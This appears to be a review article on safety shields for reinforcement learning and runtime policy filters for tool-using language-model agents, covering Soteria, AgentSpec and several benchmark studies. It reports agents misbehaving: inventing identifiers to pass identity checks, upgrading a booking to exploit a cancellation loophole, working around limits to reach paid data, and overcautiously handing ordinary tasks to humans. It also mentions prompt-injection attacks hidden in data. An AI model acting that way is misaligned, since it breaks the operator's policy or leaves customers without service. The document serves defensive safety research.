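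The method has no upper limit on calculation time, so the agent may reach a junction before the answer is ready and have to wait. The method therefore suits a warehouse robot better than an aircraft. It also misses dangers beyond the last step it calculates, as it did with the ghosts in Pac-Man.

### A toolkit for shielded training

Building a shield used to require expertise that many reinforcement learning researchers lack. *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (Pranger and Könighofer, 2026) presents TempestPy, a software library that adds shields to standard training programs. It comes with MiniGridSafe, a set of grid environments with slippery floors and moving opponents. The software generates the shield's model directly from the environment, so the model matches the environment.

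They report two experiments, each averaged over five training runs. In one, the agent has to cross slippery tiles beside a pool of lava, with a 10 per cent chance of slipping in the direction a tile slopes. Shields with risk thresholds of 0.01 and 0.001 kept the agent away from the edge, and it earned high rewards early in training and fell into the lava only a few times. Without a shield, the agent eventually earned reasonable rewards but kept falling in.

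In the other experiment, an opponent patrols the route to the goal. The researchers set the threshold to 0 and had the shield assume that the opponent would always make the worst possible move for the agent. The shielded agent soon learned to reach the goal and consistently avoided capture, while the unshielded agent never learned to avoid the opponent effectively.

The few falls into the lava are consistent with how the thresholds work. A threshold of 0.001 permits some risk at each decision, and that risk adds up over the many decisions an agent makes during training. A threshold of 0 permits no risk, but it is possible only where the agent has a completely safe way to act.

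### The need for a model before learning

The main objection to shields is that they need a model of the danger before the agent has learned anything. Reinforcement learning is attractive largely because it works in unfamiliar environments, and an engineer who already had an accurate model might not need it. *Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2025) assumes that the parts of the environment that matter for safety are known. It calls this a strong assumption and notes that most shielding methods make it.

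Alshiekh and colleagues call this the main drawback of their approach but argue that no method can avoid it. If an action is safe in some states and unsafe in others, any method must be given information about which states are which. For example, an agent that starts next to an unmarked cliff would have to step off it to learn by trial and error that doing so is fatal.

The argument is sound, but it shows only that engineers need some prior information, not that they need a precise model of the whole environment. They can build the tank's shield from limits on the flow of water, without any information about heating costs. The information can also come from data gathered where mistakes are harmless, as when Jansen and colleagues observed ghosts in small mazes and reused the results in larger ones.

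Some recent shields improve their models during training. *Adaptive Probabilistic Shielding by Learning MDPs for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses ranges of probabilities instead of exact values. For example, if the data so far show that an action's risk over the next ten steps is between 1 and 6 per cent, and the limit is 5 per cent, a cautious shield blocks the action. If more data narrow the range to 1 to 4 per cent, the shield can permit it.

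Learning the model changes the shield's guarantee. *Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) also learns a model with uncertain probabilities, and its shield meets the required level of safety only with a stated confidence, because the data may be misleading. *ProSh* (2025) uses no explicit model and relies on a learned estimate of future risk, so its guarantee depends on how accurate that estimate is. The paper proposes an adjustable safety margin as future work so that the agent would also be safe early in training, when the estimate is based on the least data and the agent most needs a shield.

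### Too many states

Even with a perfect model, a shield can be impossible to calculate because there are too many states. The six-level tank has 18 states, and each additional tank of the same kind with its own valve multiplies the total by 18. Two tanks therefore have 324 states, and five have almost 1.9 million.

Leaving out irrelevant details can greatly reduce the number of states in a model. A full model of one Pac-Man maze has about 10⁵⁰ states, mainly because each dot may or may not have been eaten. The dots don't affect whether a ghost catches the player, so Jansen and colleagues dropped them, which left about 10¹² states. They also calculated the risk from each ghost separately and combined the results. The calculation for the largest maze still took about six hours on one processor core. Pranger and Könighofer say that TempestPy works only for small state spaces because it stores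 every state individually. Barrier functions avoid listing states, but they require a suitable formula for the machine's motion.

A shield can also be slow to run. Corsi, Amir and colleagues measured this in *Verification-Guided Shielding for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2024), using agents that steer through a simple two-dimensional world. Checking every action against 1,000 formulas increased computing time by a factor of 31 to 40, although the shield changed only 5 to 11 per cent of the actions.

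Their solution is to switch the shield off where the agent does not need it. After training, a program divides the possible inputs to the agent's neural network into regions and looks for regions where the network always acts safely. A verification tool then proves that it does, or finds a counterexample. The shield runs only in the remaining regions, which may contain unsafe behaviour. The program merges these into fewer, larger ones so that the agent can quickly check whether it is inside one.

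This reduced the increase in computing time to a factor of 13 to 22, and the shield was active for 29 to 45 per cent of the steps. The proofs took about two hours for each network. In a second task, robot navigation, the savings reached 71 per cent, but the researchers used statistical estimates of which regions were safe instead of proofs.

The proofs also revealed dangers that ordinary testing had missed. Corsi and colleagues selected the five best of more than 250 trained networks. None of the five had collided with anything in 100 random trials, but the verification tool found inputs that would make each of them cause a collision.

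Verification-guided shielding reduces the computation needed to run a shield but doesn't make the shield easier to build. Someone still has to supply a model and a requirement, and the program that constructs the shield must handle as many states as before. The proofs also apply only to the network that was verified. Each training update changes the network, so an agent that is still learning has no proven regions where it can switch off its shield.

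## Written company policies as formal rules: the Soteria system

Engineers can write the requirement for a water tank or a grid as a short formula, but a company that wants a language-model agent to serve its customers usually starts with pages of written policy. Soteria, a system from Princeton University and the software company Snowflake, turns the policy into formulas and tries to prove that the agent's plan obeys them before the agent acts. It then checks each action.

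### Why a written policy is only a request

A language model on its own produces only text. To let it act, developers run it inside an ordinary program that carries out its tool calls, such as "cancel a reservation", and adds each result to the text the model reads next.

The company's policy is usually part of the same text. Barres, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *τ²-Bench*, built a test for customer-service agents in which a second language model plays the customer. The agent's instructions tell it to "always follow the policy" and then give the policy in full. The airline version rules out cancelling a trip once the customer has flown any part of it. Otherwise it allows a cancellation in four cases:

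- the customer booked within the last 24 hours
- the airline cancelled the flight
- the booking is in business class
- the customer has insurance that covers the reason for cancelling

The cancellation tool checks none of this, and the policy requires the agent to confirm that the rules apply before calling it. The written policy therefore influences the model's behavior but can't prevent it from breaking the rules.

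*Enforcing Temporal Constraints for LLM Agents* (Kamath, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) gives an example from an online shop. A customer who had paid by credit card demanded a refund to a PayPal account. The policy allowed refunds only to the original payment method or a gift card, but Claude Sonnet 4.5 tried to send the money to PayPal. Without a filter, Claude Sonnet 4.5's conformance (the share of tasks in which an agent violates no requirement) was 77.4 per cent, and GPT-5's was 83.7 per cent.

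In *Towards Verifiably Safe Tool Use for LLM Agents*, Doshi, Hong and colleagues (2026) conclude that a filter independent of the agent should enforce the rules.

### AgentSpec: a trigger, a condition and a response

*AgentSpec* (Wang, Poskitt and Sun, 2025) presents a small language for writing such rules. Each rule has a triggering event, a condition to check and a response. In one example, the trigger is a money transfer, the condition is that the recipient is not a family member, and the response is to ask the user. When the user tells the agent to send $100 to Bob, the agent sends it if Bob is the user's son, but waits for approval if he is a new colleague.

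The response can also be to stop the task, to run a fixed action such as slowing a car, or to have the language model reconsider. Reconsidering gives the weakest protection, because the model may make the same mistake again.

Wang and colleagues tested AgentSpec in three settings. In a simulated household, a robot without rules carried out up to 79 per cent of dangerous instructions, depending on the category, while a robot with rules carried out none. The rules reduced success on safe tasks only from 58.6 to 54.3 per cent. One rule, which stops the robot from pouring liquid onto anything that should stay dry, covered 96 of the 250 dangerous situations. In simulated driving, the rules prevented every violation in eight scenarios.

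The third setting was an agent that writes and runs computer programs. The rules flagged 333 programs, but human reviewers judged 58 of them, about one in six, to be harmless. Checking a rule took a few milliseconds, while the agents needed 10 to 25 seconds to complete a task.

People wrote these rules from descriptions of the risks in the tests, so the results are weaker evidence about dangers that nobody has listed. Rules written by a language model had other faults, such as one that banned all pouring, even to water a houseplant.

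AgentSpec also has limits as a way to enforce company policy. Kamath and colleagues point out that its rules cannot refer to the data that tools read and change, such as the payment method stored with an order. When a rule blocks a call, the agent has to work out for itself how to finish the task.

### From the policy to contracts and rules

*SOTERIA* (He, Desai and colleagues, 2026) addresses both problems. A language model first reads the policy and the tool descriptions and drafts formal statements. People then go through the policy clause by clause, correct the draft and add what is missing.

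Some of the statements are tool contracts. A contract has a precondition, which must hold before the call, and a postcondition, which should hold afterwards. For a payment tool, the precondition might be that the amount is positive and the payment method is valid, and the postcondition that the tool returns a confirmation number.

The others are rules about the trace, which here lists each tool call with its inputs and result. The rule that the agent must check for flown flights before it cancels a reservation becomes

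∀c: Cancel. ∃c′: No-Flown. c′ ≺ c ∧ c′.reservation = c.reservation ∧ c′.result = true.

In words, for every call c that cancels a reservation, there must be an earlier call c′ to the tool No-Flown for the same reservation. The result of c′ must be "true", meaning the customer has not flown any part of the trip.

Rules can also require a value to come from a particular source. For example, a refund amount must depend on the result of the reservation lookup. Soteria records which tool results contributed to each value, so it can catch an amount that the model made up. It would not catch a refund of twice the fare if the agent calculated it from the reservation, unless another rule set the correct amount.

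The work took a few hours for each of the three sets of tasks in the evaluation and produced 98 formulas.

### Finding a missing check before any call

Soteria's planner is a language model that writes its plan as a guarded transition system, a kind of flowchart that a program can analyse. The plan consists of states (stages of the task) and transitions between them, which may call a tool. A transition can have a guard, a condition that must be true before the agent may take that transition.

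Suppose a customer asks to cancel a reservation, and the planner produces this plan:

| State | Action | Next state |
|---|---|---|
| Look up | Get the reservation | Check age |
| Check age | Calculate the hours since booking | Decide |
| Decide | None | Cancel if the hours are 24 or fewer, otherwise Refuse |
| Cancel | Cancel the reservation | Done |

The plan follows the 24-hour limit but doesn't check whether any flights have already been flown. It would let a customer book in the morning, fly at noon and cancel in the evening.

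Soteria translates the plan and the rules into Dafny, a programming language with a verifier that tries to prove statements about every possible run of a program. Soteria also adds a counter to number the tool calls and a log for each tool the rules mention. Dafny doesn't call the airline's tools. It treats each tool's result as any value the contract allows, so the proof has to hold for every reservation, not just this customer's.

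The plan can end in Refuse or Done. If it ends in Refuse, the log of cancellations is empty and the rule holds, because it applies only to cancellations. If it ends in Done, the log of cancellations has one entry, and the rule requires a matching earlier entry in the log for No-Flown. That log is empty, so the proof fails. Before the agent has called any tools, Soteria reports the failed rule to the planner, which tries again.

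A correct plan adds a state that calls No-Flown for the same reservation and continues towards the cancellation only if the result is "true". A plan that made the call but ignored the result would fail again, because the contract allows No-Flown to return "false".

Dafny also checks that each call meets its tool's precondition and that the plan cannot get stuck. If the guards in the Decide state were "fewer than 24 hours" and "more than 24 hours", the agent would have no next step for a customer who had booked exactly 24 hours earlier.

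Soteria keeps a library of verified sub-plans for common procedures, such as cancelling or refunding. The planner can use each one in a larger plan as if it were a single tool with its own contract. In a test with GPT-5.4-mini on airline tasks, 65 of 68 plans passed within the limit of eight retries when sub-plans were available, compared with 38 of 60 without them. When no version passes in full, Soteria uses the one that satisfies the most checks and warns the agent about the rules it could not prove.

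*CaMeLoT* (Nikolaou, 2026) also checks whole plans. It turns each plan into a finite model and searches that model exhaustively before the agent calls any tool. If a sequence of steps breaks a rule, the agent receives that sequence and can repair the plan.

### Steps that must come later

Checking the whole plan also helps with liveness properties, which a monitor cannot enforce by blocking calls. For example, one of Soteria's rules requires the agent to read a file back after writing it to confirm the contents.

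The plan has to read a file after writing it. Soteria does not allow loops in plans, so every path through a plan ends after a limited number of steps, and Dafny checks the rule at each ending. If any path writes a file and finishes without reading it, the proof fails.

The proof covers the plan rather than the agent's behaviour. An agent that departs from its plan or crashes just after writing the file may never read it. Soteria checks for unfinished obligations at the end of the task, but by then the agent has already written the file. Only two of the 98 formulas require a later step, so the evaluation provides little evidence about this kind of rule.

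### A check on every call

The agent receives the plan as a worklist that shrinks as results arrive. If the booking turns out to be 26 hours old, the cancellation branch disappears and only the refusal remains. The agent can still call tools outside the plan, for example to answer a question about another reservation. Soteria has a strict mode that permits only the calls in the plan.

Because the agent may depart from the plan, a monitor checks every proposed call. It adds the call to the trace so far and tests the relevant formulas. If the agent tries to cancel before checking for flown flights, the monitor blocks the call and reports which check is missing. The agent can then call No-Flown and try again. The monitor adds very little time because it compares recorded values instead of proving anything.

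He and colleagues measured each part's contribution by adding the parts one at a time and testing the system on 50 airline tasks. Safe success is the share of tasks the agent completed correctly without violating a requirement.

| Parts in use | GPT-5.4-mini: conformance | GPT-5.4-mini: safe success | Gemini 3 Flash: conformance | Gemini 3 Flash: safe success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plan without proof | 74% | 44% | 54% | 32% |
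| Proof added | 80% | 46% | 56% | 32% |
| Sub-plans added | 80% | 50% | 58% | 38% |
| Monitor added | 100% | 60% | 100% | 62% |

Without the monitor, GPT-5.4-mini broke a rule in a fifth of the tasks and Gemini 3 Flash in about two fifths. Most of GPT-5.4-mini's plans passed verification, so unverified plans cannot account for all of its violations. Verifying a plan does not ensure that the agent follows it.

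Full conformance does not require a plan. Agent-C, a system by Kamath and colleagues that checks each tool call as the model generates it, also reached 100 per cent conformance on similar retail and airline tasks. The argument for a verified plan is that it helps an agent finish the task after an action is blocked, when an agent without a plan may be unable to continue. The ablation supports this only indirectly, because it does not include a version with the monitor but no plan, and He and colleagues did not compare Soteria with Agent-C.

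### Results on 207 tasks

The full evaluation used 50 airline tasks and 114 retail tasks from τ²-Bench, and 43 tasks from Toolathlon, a benchmark of long office and computing jobs. The four models were GPT-5.4-mini, Gemini 3 Flash, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.6. Their developers have since released newer models.

Soteria had 100 per cent conformance with every model on every benchmark. He and colleagues compared it with AgentSpec, Agent Behavioral Contracts, a judge model that reviewed each call, and agents with no filter. None of these exceeded 93 per cent.

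The table gives the share of tasks that the agents completed without a filter, whether or not they broke a rule, followed by the safe success of three of the systems:

| Benchmark | Model | Completed, no filter | Safe success, no filter | Safe success, AgentSpec | Safe success, Soteria |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Airline | GPT-5.4-mini | 48% | 34% | 50% | 60% |
| Airline | Gemini 3 Flash | 52% | 28% | 36% | 62% |
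| Airline | Claude Haiku 4.5 | 58% | 30% | 26% | 70% |
| Airline | Claude Opus 4.6 | 64% | 52% | 56% | 88% |
| Retail | GPT-5.4-mini | 27.2% | 20.2% | 19.3% | 35.1% |
| Retail | Gemini 3 Flash | 37.7% | 34.2% | 32.5% | 45.6% |
| Retail | Claude Haiku 4.5 | 38.6% | 31.6% | 29.8% | 56.1% |
| Retail | Claude Opus 4.6 | 53.5% | 46.5% | 37.7% | 90.4% |
| Toolathlon | GPT-5.4-mini | 11.6% | 2.3% | 0% | 11.6% |
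| Toolathlon | Gemini 3 Flash | 14.0% | 2.3% | 0% | 16.3% |
| Toolathlon | Claude Haiku 4.5 | 16.3% | 4.7% | 2.3% | 9.3% |
| Toolathlon | Claude Opus 4.6 | 30.2% | 11.6% | 9.3% | 18.6% |

The largest gain, for Claude Opus 4.6 on retail tasks, came mainly from the plan. Without a filter, the model was often too cautious. In one task it identified the customer, the order and the product, but then passed the customer to a human instead of making the exchange. It handed over 23 tasks like this. With a plan that named the action to take, it took the required action every time.

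The Toolathlon tasks are hard, and every system scored low on them. *The Tool Decathlon* (2025), which introduced the benchmark, reports that the best model at the time completed 38.6 per cent of the full set. He and colleagues also used a low reasoning setting for the models that had one, which may have reduced the scores further.

Some models completed fewer of these tasks with Soteria. Claude Opus 4.6 completed 13 of the 43 without a filter, five of them safely, and eight with Soteria, all safely. Whether that is an improvement depends on how much the violations matter, and some were minor, such as failing to read a file back.

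An agent can also conform to the rules in most tasks while completing few of them. On Toolathlon, GPT-5.4-mini with AgentSpec conformed in 93 per cent of the tasks but completed only one, and it broke a rule in doing so.

The main results come from a single attempt at each task. He and colleagues repeated the airline test five times with GPT-5.4-mini, with three planning retries instead of eight to save money. Soteria's average safe success was 50.8 per cent, against 48.0 per cent for AgentSpec, and the confidence intervals overlapped, so Soteria's lead over the simpler monitor is uncertain in that setting. Soteria's conformance was still 100 per cent, against 91.2 per cent for AgentSpec.

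Soteria usually costs more in conversations because the planner writes a new plan each time the customer replies. On airline tasks, the average cost per task rose from $0.03 to $0.13 for GPT-5.4-mini and from $0.32 to $0.80 for Claude Opus 4.6. A higher success rate can make up for this. For Claude Opus 4.6 on retail tasks, dividing the cost by the success rate gives about $0.71 per safely completed task with Soteria and $0.80 without a filter. Toolathlon tasks need only one plan, and Soteria cut Claude Opus 4.6's cost per task on them from $0.97 to $0.43.

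### What "zero violations" means

Zero violations means that no trace broke any of the formulas that people had written and checked. He and colleagues corrected some formulas and added missing ones while auditing the results. The monitor enforces the same formulas that the evaluation uses to count violations, so it should block almost every action that would count as one. The 100 per cent figure shows that the software works as designed, but not that the agents followed the airline's policy in every respect.

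Some parts of the policy have no formula. For example, the agent must describe any change to a booking and get an explicit "yes" from the customer before making it. Soteria's trace contains tool calls but not the conversation, so an agent that cancelled without asking would still conform. *PolicyGuard* (2026) divides the same airline policy into 43 requirements and classifies 29 of them as impossible to check from a single call's inputs, because they depend on the conversation or on an earlier lookup. Soteria can handle the ones that depend on a lookup. *LEANGUARD* (2026), which also turns the τ²-Bench policies into formal rules, likewise covers only the part that a filter can enforce on tool calls.

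Other formulas are looser than the policy. The policy lets an insured customer cancel only for a reason that the insurance covers, such as illness or bad weather. Soteria's formula checks whether the customer has insurance but not why they are cancelling, so cancelling because of a change of plans would count as conforming.

A formula can also match the policy's wording and still leave a loophole. In one airline task, GPT-5.4-mini without a filter upgraded a booking to business class, which made it eligible for cancellation, and then cancelled it. The benchmark gave the agent full marks. He and colleagues call the upgrade a workaround that the policy does not permit. Their monitor would have blocked the cancellation because the agent had not checked for flown flights. But if the agent had made that check and looked up the upgraded booking again, the cancellation would have satisfied their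 formulas.

A few formulas are stricter than the published airline policy. One requires an agent that has looked up a reservation to check for flown flights before it transfers the customer to a human. The policy contains no such rule, so agents without Soteria may have violated some requirements that were not in their instructions.

Even a perfect set of formulas would depend on accurate tool contracts. Suppose No-Flown reads a database that the airline updates only overnight. The customer who flew at noon asks that evening to cancel, No-Flown returns "true", and the agent cancels a trip the customer has already taken. The proof is valid and the monitor reports no violation, because both rely on the tool's answer.

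Soteria compares each result with the tool's postcondition and aborts the task if they disagree. This check would catch a cancellation tool that returned a reservation still marked as active, but not a wrong answer in the right form. It also happens only after the tool has run, when any damage may be hard to undo.

A company can test its own tools, but agents increasingly use tools from outside suppliers. Doshi and colleagues propose that every tool carry labels that show what it can do, whether its data is confidential and how far to trust its output. They expect the labels on in-house tools to be reliable. For tools from an open market, they suggest that companies use only trusted suppliers or require someone to certify the labels first.

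## What blocking does to the task: the verifier tax

Soteria gives an agent a verified plan to continue with after a block. Most filters for language-model agents only block the call and return a message. The agent must then find a permitted way to finish the task or recognize that it should decline the request.

Two 2026 studies with simulated airline customers seem to conflict on how well agents complete tasks when a filter blocks some of their actions. In one, the filter stopped up to 94 per cent of non-compliant actions, but almost no task ended both correctly and without a violation. In the other, blocking forbidden actions raised the task completion rate by about 12 percentage points.

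### Many blocked actions, few safe successes

*The Verifier Tax* (Sah, Sah and colleagues, 2026) tested two language models, GPT-OSS-20B and GLM-4-9B, on the 50 airline tasks and 115 retail tasks of τ-bench, the predecessor of τ²-bench. An agent completes a task if the company's database ends in the correct state.

The paper compares three designs. In the simplest, the model calls tools directly, with no check. In Triad, the same model plans the next step, proposes an action, and then reviews the proposal under separate instructions before the action takes effect. Triad-Safety adds the company's rules to the reviewer's instructions. When the reviewer rejects a proposal, the agent receives the reason and tries again. After three rejections in one turn, the last proposal goes through anyway, so the filter can let through violations it has recognised.

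Each model attempted every task three times with each design, for a total of 2,970 runs. A program then searched the records for three kinds of violations: changing data before verifying the customer's identity, making an irreversible change without the customer's consent, and using made-up details, such as an order number that did not come from the customer or a tool.

For GPT-OSS-20B on retail tasks, the reviewer stopped 94.1 per cent of non-compliant proposals. The table gives the share of tasks completed, followed by safe success:

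| Tasks | Model | No reviewer | Triad | Triad-Safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Airline | GPT-OSS-20B | 22.7%; 0.0% | 25.3%; 0.7% | 23.3%; 0.0% |
| Airline | GLM-4-9B | 28.7%; 0.7% | 26.0%; 5.3% | 25.3%; 4.7% |
| Retail | GPT-OSS-20B | 21.2%; 0.0% | 20.0%; 0.0% | 21.5%; 0.6% |
| Retail | GLM-4-9B | 4.9%; 2.6% | 5.5%; 4.4% | 5.5%; 2.9% |

Safe success was below 5 per cent in all but one setting. It was no higher without the reviewer, so the reviewer did not cause this. With GLM-4-9B, the reviewer raised safe success slightly. The share of tasks completed rose or fell by at most 3.4 percentage points with the reviewer.

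The clearest drawback was extra computation. The designs with a reviewer processed 2.0 to 2.8 times as much text, although some of that came from the planning step. Sah and colleagues call this extra computation the "verifier tax". *Toward Safe LLM Agents* instead uses the term for the gap between the high share of actions blocked and the low share of tasks completed safely.

### Why so few tasks ended safely

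An interception rate of 94.1 per cent is hard to reconcile with a safe success of almost zero. Suppose an agent makes five forbidden proposals in a task, and the reviewer stops each with probability 0.941. The chance that at least one gets through is 1 − 0.941⁵, or about 26 per cent. But about 97 per cent of the retail tasks that GPT-OSS-20B completed under Triad-Safety contained a violation. The interception rate therefore probably excludes many violations that the reviewer did not recognise.

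Over 93 per cent of GPT-OSS-20B's retail violations involved made-up details. The agent got past the identity check with information the customer had not given. A reviewer that judges the wording of a proposal can easily miss this, because an invented identifier looks like a real one. Sah and colleagues propose a check in ordinary code that accepts an identifier only if it appears in an earlier tool result. Soteria's record of where each value came from serves a similar purpose.

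Agents also made up details when they had no reviewer, so blocking did not create the problem. Other models also get around restrictions. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes four kinds of unintended action by Claude, two of which involved working around a limit, for example to reach data that required a token or a fee.

Failed replanning was another cause. Sah and colleagues estimate that after nearly 85 per cent of interventions, the agent found no safe alternative and either repeated itself or stalled. However, rejections alone coincided with only a small drop in task completion. In the two designs with a reviewer, agents completed 21.3 per cent of tasks when they met neither a rejection nor a tool error, 18.7 per cent when they met only rejections, and 7.7 per cent when they met both. Harder tasks may produce more rejections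 and errors, so blocking may not explain these differences.

Longer conversations helped GLM-4-9B much more than GPT-OSS-20B. GPT-OSS-20B had 15 turns for each task. In a separate test on retail tasks, doubling that limit raised its completion rate from 3.2 to 5.2 per cent, and higher limits, up to 80 turns, added nothing more. GLM-4-9B took more turns to finish tasks. Without a reviewer, it had completed 17.3 per cent of the airline tasks by turn 15 and 28.7 per cent by turn 30.

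More attempts within a turn would not have helped much either. Only 28 runs reached three rejections in a row, and one of them succeeded. The reviewer gave the same reason each time, and the agent did not act on it.

In one run, the agent recovers after the reviewer blocks its plan. A customer asks for a full refund on a flight they say they booked ten hours ago. The agent looks up the booking, finds that it is more than 24 hours old, and plans the refund anyway. After the reviewer rejects the refund, the agent explains the rule and offers to transfer the customer to a human. The customer insists, but the agent keeps to the recorded date and makes the transfer.

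Sah and colleagues present this as a safe recovery by GPT-OSS-20B under Triad-Safety, but they report no safe successes for that model on airline tasks in that design. Either the run was not part of the main experiment, or the program that counted violations was stricter than their description suggests.

### Checks that raised task success

In the refund example, the block helped the agent complete the task because the correct outcome was to leave the booking alone. Reddy, Challaram and Basu (2026), in *Reason Less, Verify More*, measured this effect on the 50 airline tasks of τ²-bench.

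The airline's tools do not enforce its policy, so an agent that cancels a booking the customer has no right to cancel gets no error and may report success. The agent has still failed the task, because the database is now wrong. These silent failures made up 78 per cent of all failures by GPT-4o mini, a small, cheap model.

Reddy and colleagues wrote four checks in ordinary code, which read the database before a change takes effect:

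- a cancellation must meet the airline's conditions
- a baggage change must match the customer's allowance
- the number of passengers on a booking cannot change
- the agent must read a record before changing it

When a check blocks a call, the agent receives the reason and can try something else. The checks do not use a language model.

| Agent | Runs of each task | Completed without checks | Completed with checks |
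|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 5 | 29.6% | 42.0% |
| GPT-4o mini, repeat with new random seeds | 15 | 30.8% | 43.1% |
| GPT-5.2 | 5 | 61.2% | 71.6% |

The repeat test makes it unlikely that the gain with GPT-4o mini was due to chance. The gain with GPT-5.2 is less certain, since its 95 per cent confidence interval runs from 0.4 to 20.8 percentage points and nobody repeated the test with that model.

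The improvement came mainly from tasks in which a check blocked an action. On those 26 tasks, GPT-4o mini's success rate rose from 13.8 to 33.1 per cent. On the other 24, it rose from 46.7 to 51.7 per cent, which could be chance. The agent also became more consistent, completing 26 per cent of tasks in all five runs, up from 8 per cent.

In one task, the customer gives false information to obtain a cancellation. Agents with the checks handled it correctly in all 16 runs, while agents without them did so at most once in 16. The cancellation check reads the booking itself, so the customer's story doesn't affect it. In another task, GPT-4o mini repeatedly hit the same block and failed all five times.

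The checks varied greatly in quality. Reddy and colleagues compared each blocked call with the correct solution to the task. The cancellation check blocked 161 calls, all correctly, while the baggage check blocked 42, 40 of them by mistake. When the researchers removed the checks one at a time, task success fell only when they removed the cancellation check.

They also tried checks on eight retail tasks, where the tools already refuse many forbidden calls and return an error, which leaves less silent damage for the checks to prevent. The success rate fell from 62.5 to 57.8 per cent with the checks. Chance could explain the difference, and a bug in the checks accounted for much of it.

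The gain might be smaller on new tasks, because Reddy and colleagues wrote the checks for the same airline policy and tested them on the same 50 tasks throughout. They also did not test whether a stronger reminder of the rules would have worked as well, although a reminder would probably not help an agent that believes a false booking date.

### Why the two results differ

The studies contradict each other less than their headline figures suggest, because they count different things. Reddy and colleagues count every completed task, even if the agent broke another rule. The near-zero figures from Sah and colleagues count only tasks with no violations. When all completed tasks are counted, Reddy's checks helped and Sah's reviewer made little difference.

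The type of filter could explain this. The cancellation check compares a booking with fixed conditions, while Sah's reviewer was the same model that had proposed the action, so it could repeat its own mistake. The studies also used different models as agents, and Reddy and colleagues used a later version of the airline tasks with corrected answers. Most of Sah's tasks were retail tasks, where Reddy's checks had also brought no gain.

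*LEANGUARD* suggests that using code for the checks is not enough by itself to prevent a loss in task completion. Its filter checked the calls of five Qwen models against formal rules on τ²-bench, and no forbidden call took effect. The agents completed 72.7 per cent of tasks without the filter, 68.9 per cent when it refused calls without explanation, and 70.9 per cent when it gave the reason and a hint. Chance could explain the difference between 72.7 and 70.9 per cent.

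The number of harmful changes that a filter can prevent may matter more. Without the filter, the Qwen agents made forbidden changes to the data in at least 28 of 1,390 runs, or about 2 per cent. Reddy's checks blocked something in 83 of 250 runs with GPT-4o mini, and most of the blocks came from rules that the checks applied correctly. When agents seldom corrupt the data, a filter can rescue few tasks by preventing corruption, and any false blocks or failed recoveries matter more.

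The Qwen agents rarely met the missing requirement and then got a denied action through. They did so for 5.5 per cent of denied actions after a bare refusal and 9.1 per cent after an explanation. The ideal figure is well below 100 per cent, because some denied actions should never happen, but the agents made little use of the explanations.

A filter can also change the call so that the agent doesn't have to recover from a block. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* cites Agent-C, which steers the model to a compliant call as the model writes it. With Agent-C, GPT-5's task success rose from 66.1 to 70.6 per cent.

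### False blocks from general rules

Blocking costs more when the action was acceptable. Judge models make such mistakes, but so do exact rules if they are too general.

*Formal Runtime Verification for Tool-Using LLM Agents* (Kekatos, Lekidis and colleagues, 2026) presents five rules intended for agents of any kind. Each requires approval before one type of action: deleting data, switching off a protection, paying money, sending information out, or changing a device's settings. The paper applies the rules to recorded runs of GPT-4o on AgentDojo, a benchmark that includes banking, travel and office tasks, some with attacks hidden in the data the agent reads.

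The rules fired in 70.1 per cent of the successful attacks and 29.3 per cent of harmless runs (36 of 123; 95 per cent confidence interval 22.0 to 37.8). They fired in 79.2 per cent of harmless banking runs, because paying people is a normal part of banking.

Much of the trouble came from missing information in the logs. The payment rule should allow any payment the user has approved. But an AgentDojo run has only one user message, at the start, so the user can never approve anything the agent proposes, and the rule prohibits every payment. The logs also had no timestamps, which ruled out testing requirements such as "consent must be less than 24 hours old".

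This is a fault of the benchmark, not of agents' logs in general. Kekatos and colleagues also examined 1,980 recorded runs from τ-bench, whose policy requires the agent to ask for confirmation. In 52.5 per cent of those runs, the customer gave explicit permission before the agent changed any data.

More specific rules did better. The payment rule alone fired in 44.0 per cent of harmless banking runs. A version that fires only if the payee is not in the account's earlier records reduced this to 24.0 per cent, but it caught 70.0 per cent of successful attacks, down from 79.2 per cent. With only 25 harmless banking runs, the exact rates are uncertain.

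Kekatos and colleagues measured how often a filter would have stepped in. They could not measure how many tasks would have failed, because no agent was running that could respond to a block. *LEANGUARD* reports an example of the effect on live tasks. On a second benchmark, its filter let agents read data but not change it. Success on harmless tasks fell from 53.1 to 12.5 per cent overall, but stayed at about 75 per cent in telecom tasks, which rarely need changes.

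### Blocks triggered by outdated information

A filter may also block an acceptable action because the data has changed since the agent last read it. Many databases give each record a version number that rises with every change. If the number has risen since the agent read the record, the filter can refuse the action, since the agent may be relying on old information.

Suppose an agent reads that a dataset has passed its quality test and prepares to put it into use. Meanwhile, someone adds an audit note to the record. This raises the record's version number, so the filter blocks the agent, although the data are still fit for use. The number would also have risen if the data had failed a second quality test, and then the block would have been correct.

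In *Stale Does Not Mean Unsafe*, Zheng, Long and colleagues (2026) compared this check with two others on 16 operations, such as restarting a job or granting access. They used a real database and timed the changes to fall just before the agent's action took effect.

| What the filter requires | Harmless changes that led to a block | All attempts that ended safely and as intended |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing in the system has changed | 100% | 29.0% |
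| The record has not changed | 80% | 38.1% |
| The conditions for the action still hold | 0% | 74.4% |

None of the three let through an unsafe action of a kind the stated conditions covered. With no check, 45.5 per cent of attempts had an unsafe result.

Checking the conditions works best only if the list is complete. Zheng and colleagues added five dangers that their list did not cover, and this filter let all five through. In one case, the approval to grant access expired after the agent read it, and the list had no condition about expiry. The two cruder filters blocked that action and two of the other four simply because the record had changed.

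The message that follows a block also affects what the agent does next. Zheng and colleagues tested four small models in cases where the action had become unsafe. When the models were told only that the version had changed, and could see only a possibly outdated copy of the data, they retried the action after 48.2 per cent of blocks. When they were told which condition had failed and given the current value, they retried after 1.6 per cent. The filter still checks every retry, so a better message mainly reduces wasted attempts.

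### How certain the evidence is

*Toward Safe LLM Agents* reviewed 38 studies and graded nine of the field's main claims with GRADE, a scheme medical researchers use to rate evidence. In the review's version, a claim starts at "high" and drops one level for each of four possible weaknesses in its evidence: flaws in the studies, conflicting results, test conditions unlike real use, and too little data. Two claims ended at "moderate" and seven at "very low", the bottom level, which means the true figure is likely to differ substantially from the reported one.

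The verifier tax is one of the seven, and it dropped three levels because it rests on a single study of one kind of task, with no confidence intervals for its main figures. The low grade is reasonable, but the review overstates the claim by saying that enforcement reduces safe success. In the experiment by Sah and colleagues, safe success was about as low without a filter. Their results support the narrower claim that a filter can stop most of the violations it recognises and still leave very few tasks completed safely.

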